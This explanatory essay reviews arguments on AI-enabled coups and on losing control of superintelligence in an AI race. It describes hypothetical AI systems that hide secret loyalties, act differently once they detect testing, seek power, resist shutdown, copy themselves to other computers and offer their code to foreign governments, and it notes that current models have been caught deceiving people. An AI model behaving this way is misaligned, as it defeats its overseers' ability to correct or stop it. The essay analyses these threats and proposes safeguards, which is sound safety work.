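A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If it needs only ten, the chance is 90%. Copies of the same AI model are not independent. Depending on how the model was trained, nearly all of them will be willing to take part or nearly all will refuse. How the developer trains the model therefore matters more than the character of any one soldier or official does today.

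Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and governments to require that military AI obey the law instead of one person. They also want independent auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, and company security to stop even senior staff from tampering with them. Several groups would have access to the most powerful systems, so that no small circle could use them unobserved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

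The most practical objection is that a coup needs physical force. Armies adopt new technology slowly, and none has enough robots to replace its soldiers. For years, people will still have to guard buildings and arrest opponents, and they can refuse. This makes an early coup by a company unlikely, but the objection applies less to a president who already commands the army and mainly needs AI to replace unwilling officials.

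Rival models are another obstacle. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, so a group with exclusive access might soon face opponents with similar tools. But a coup can be over in a few days, and the opponents would have to learn of it in time to respond.

Plotters would also have trouble making an AI reliable. A secret loyalty might fail in an unfamiliar situation, or the model might reveal it. The proposed safeguards have the same weakness, since training a model to refuse to help with a coup might also fail when needed.

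The safeguards can also conflict with one another. Sharing a dangerous model widely makes it harder for a small group to dominate but gives more people the chance to misuse it. Project Glasswing reduced misuse by leaving Anthropic to decide who got Mythos, which concentrated power in one company. Training a model to refuse illegal orders requires somebody to decide in advance what counts as illegal, which is difficult when both sides of a disputed election may claim to be the lawful government. If a company decides, an elected government can fairly object that nobody elected the company.

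### When nobody controls the AI

All these cases assume that the AI does what its holder wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, treats the failure of that assumption as the third risk of a race, the first two being losing to a rival and starting a war. A country might reach superintelligence first and then be unable to control it.

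The argument begins with training, in which developers reward an AI system for doing what they want but largely do not know why it does it, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system may behave differently once it is in use, and today's leading models can often tell when somebody is testing them. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek power and resist correction.

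Switching it off might then be impossible, because the system could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. The paper also cites Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. If people feared losing control and the AI expected them to shut it down, both sides might have a reason to act first, much like two nuclear powers in a crisis.

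A race leaves less time for safety work and also affects which systems governments want. Leaders competing for influence will prefer AI that is good at gaining power, and countries that choose more modest systems may lose ground.

The risk of losing control of an AI changes how much winning the race is worth. Suppose a government values its own victory at 1 and a rival's at −0.5, provided the winner keeps control of its AI, and values loss of control by either side at −C. If the government rushes, it will certainly win but has a 30% chance of losing control, so rushing is worth 0.7 − 0.3C. If it holds back, a more careful rival will win with a 10% chance of losing control, so holding back is worth −0.45 − 0.1C. Rushing is better only if C is below 5.75. A government that thinks losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good should prefer to let the careful rival win.

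The result depends on the rival being careful. If the rival also had a 30% chance of losing control, rushing would be better for any value of C. Supporters of a race therefore have to show that their country would be at least as careful as its rival, which is harder while both are hurrying.

Nuclear deterrence might not work against an AI with copies in many countries. A government is afraid to attack because it could lose its cities in retaliation, but such an AI might have no single place that an enemy could threaten, although it would still need electricity and working computers.

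The evidence for the whole scenario is inconclusive. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Most thought the chance was lower, and the figure does not measure whether such an AI would succeed in taking over. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup argument, reviewed the evidence in the same year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that this danger is large or that it does not exist.

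Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. For that to happen, there would have to be moral truths that every intelligent being would recognise, and the AI would have to care about them. Many other philosophers deny that such truths exist. A less ambitious hope is that developers will notice a badly behaved system while it is still weak enough to correct. They have caught current models deceiving people, so detection is possible, but nobody knows how many cases they missed.

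James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's question is still a fair challenge to detailed stories about what a superintelligence would do. The physical limits he and other sceptics point to would also apply to an AI acting alone. It would have to get its inventions built, and as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories, they would have some means of stopping it.
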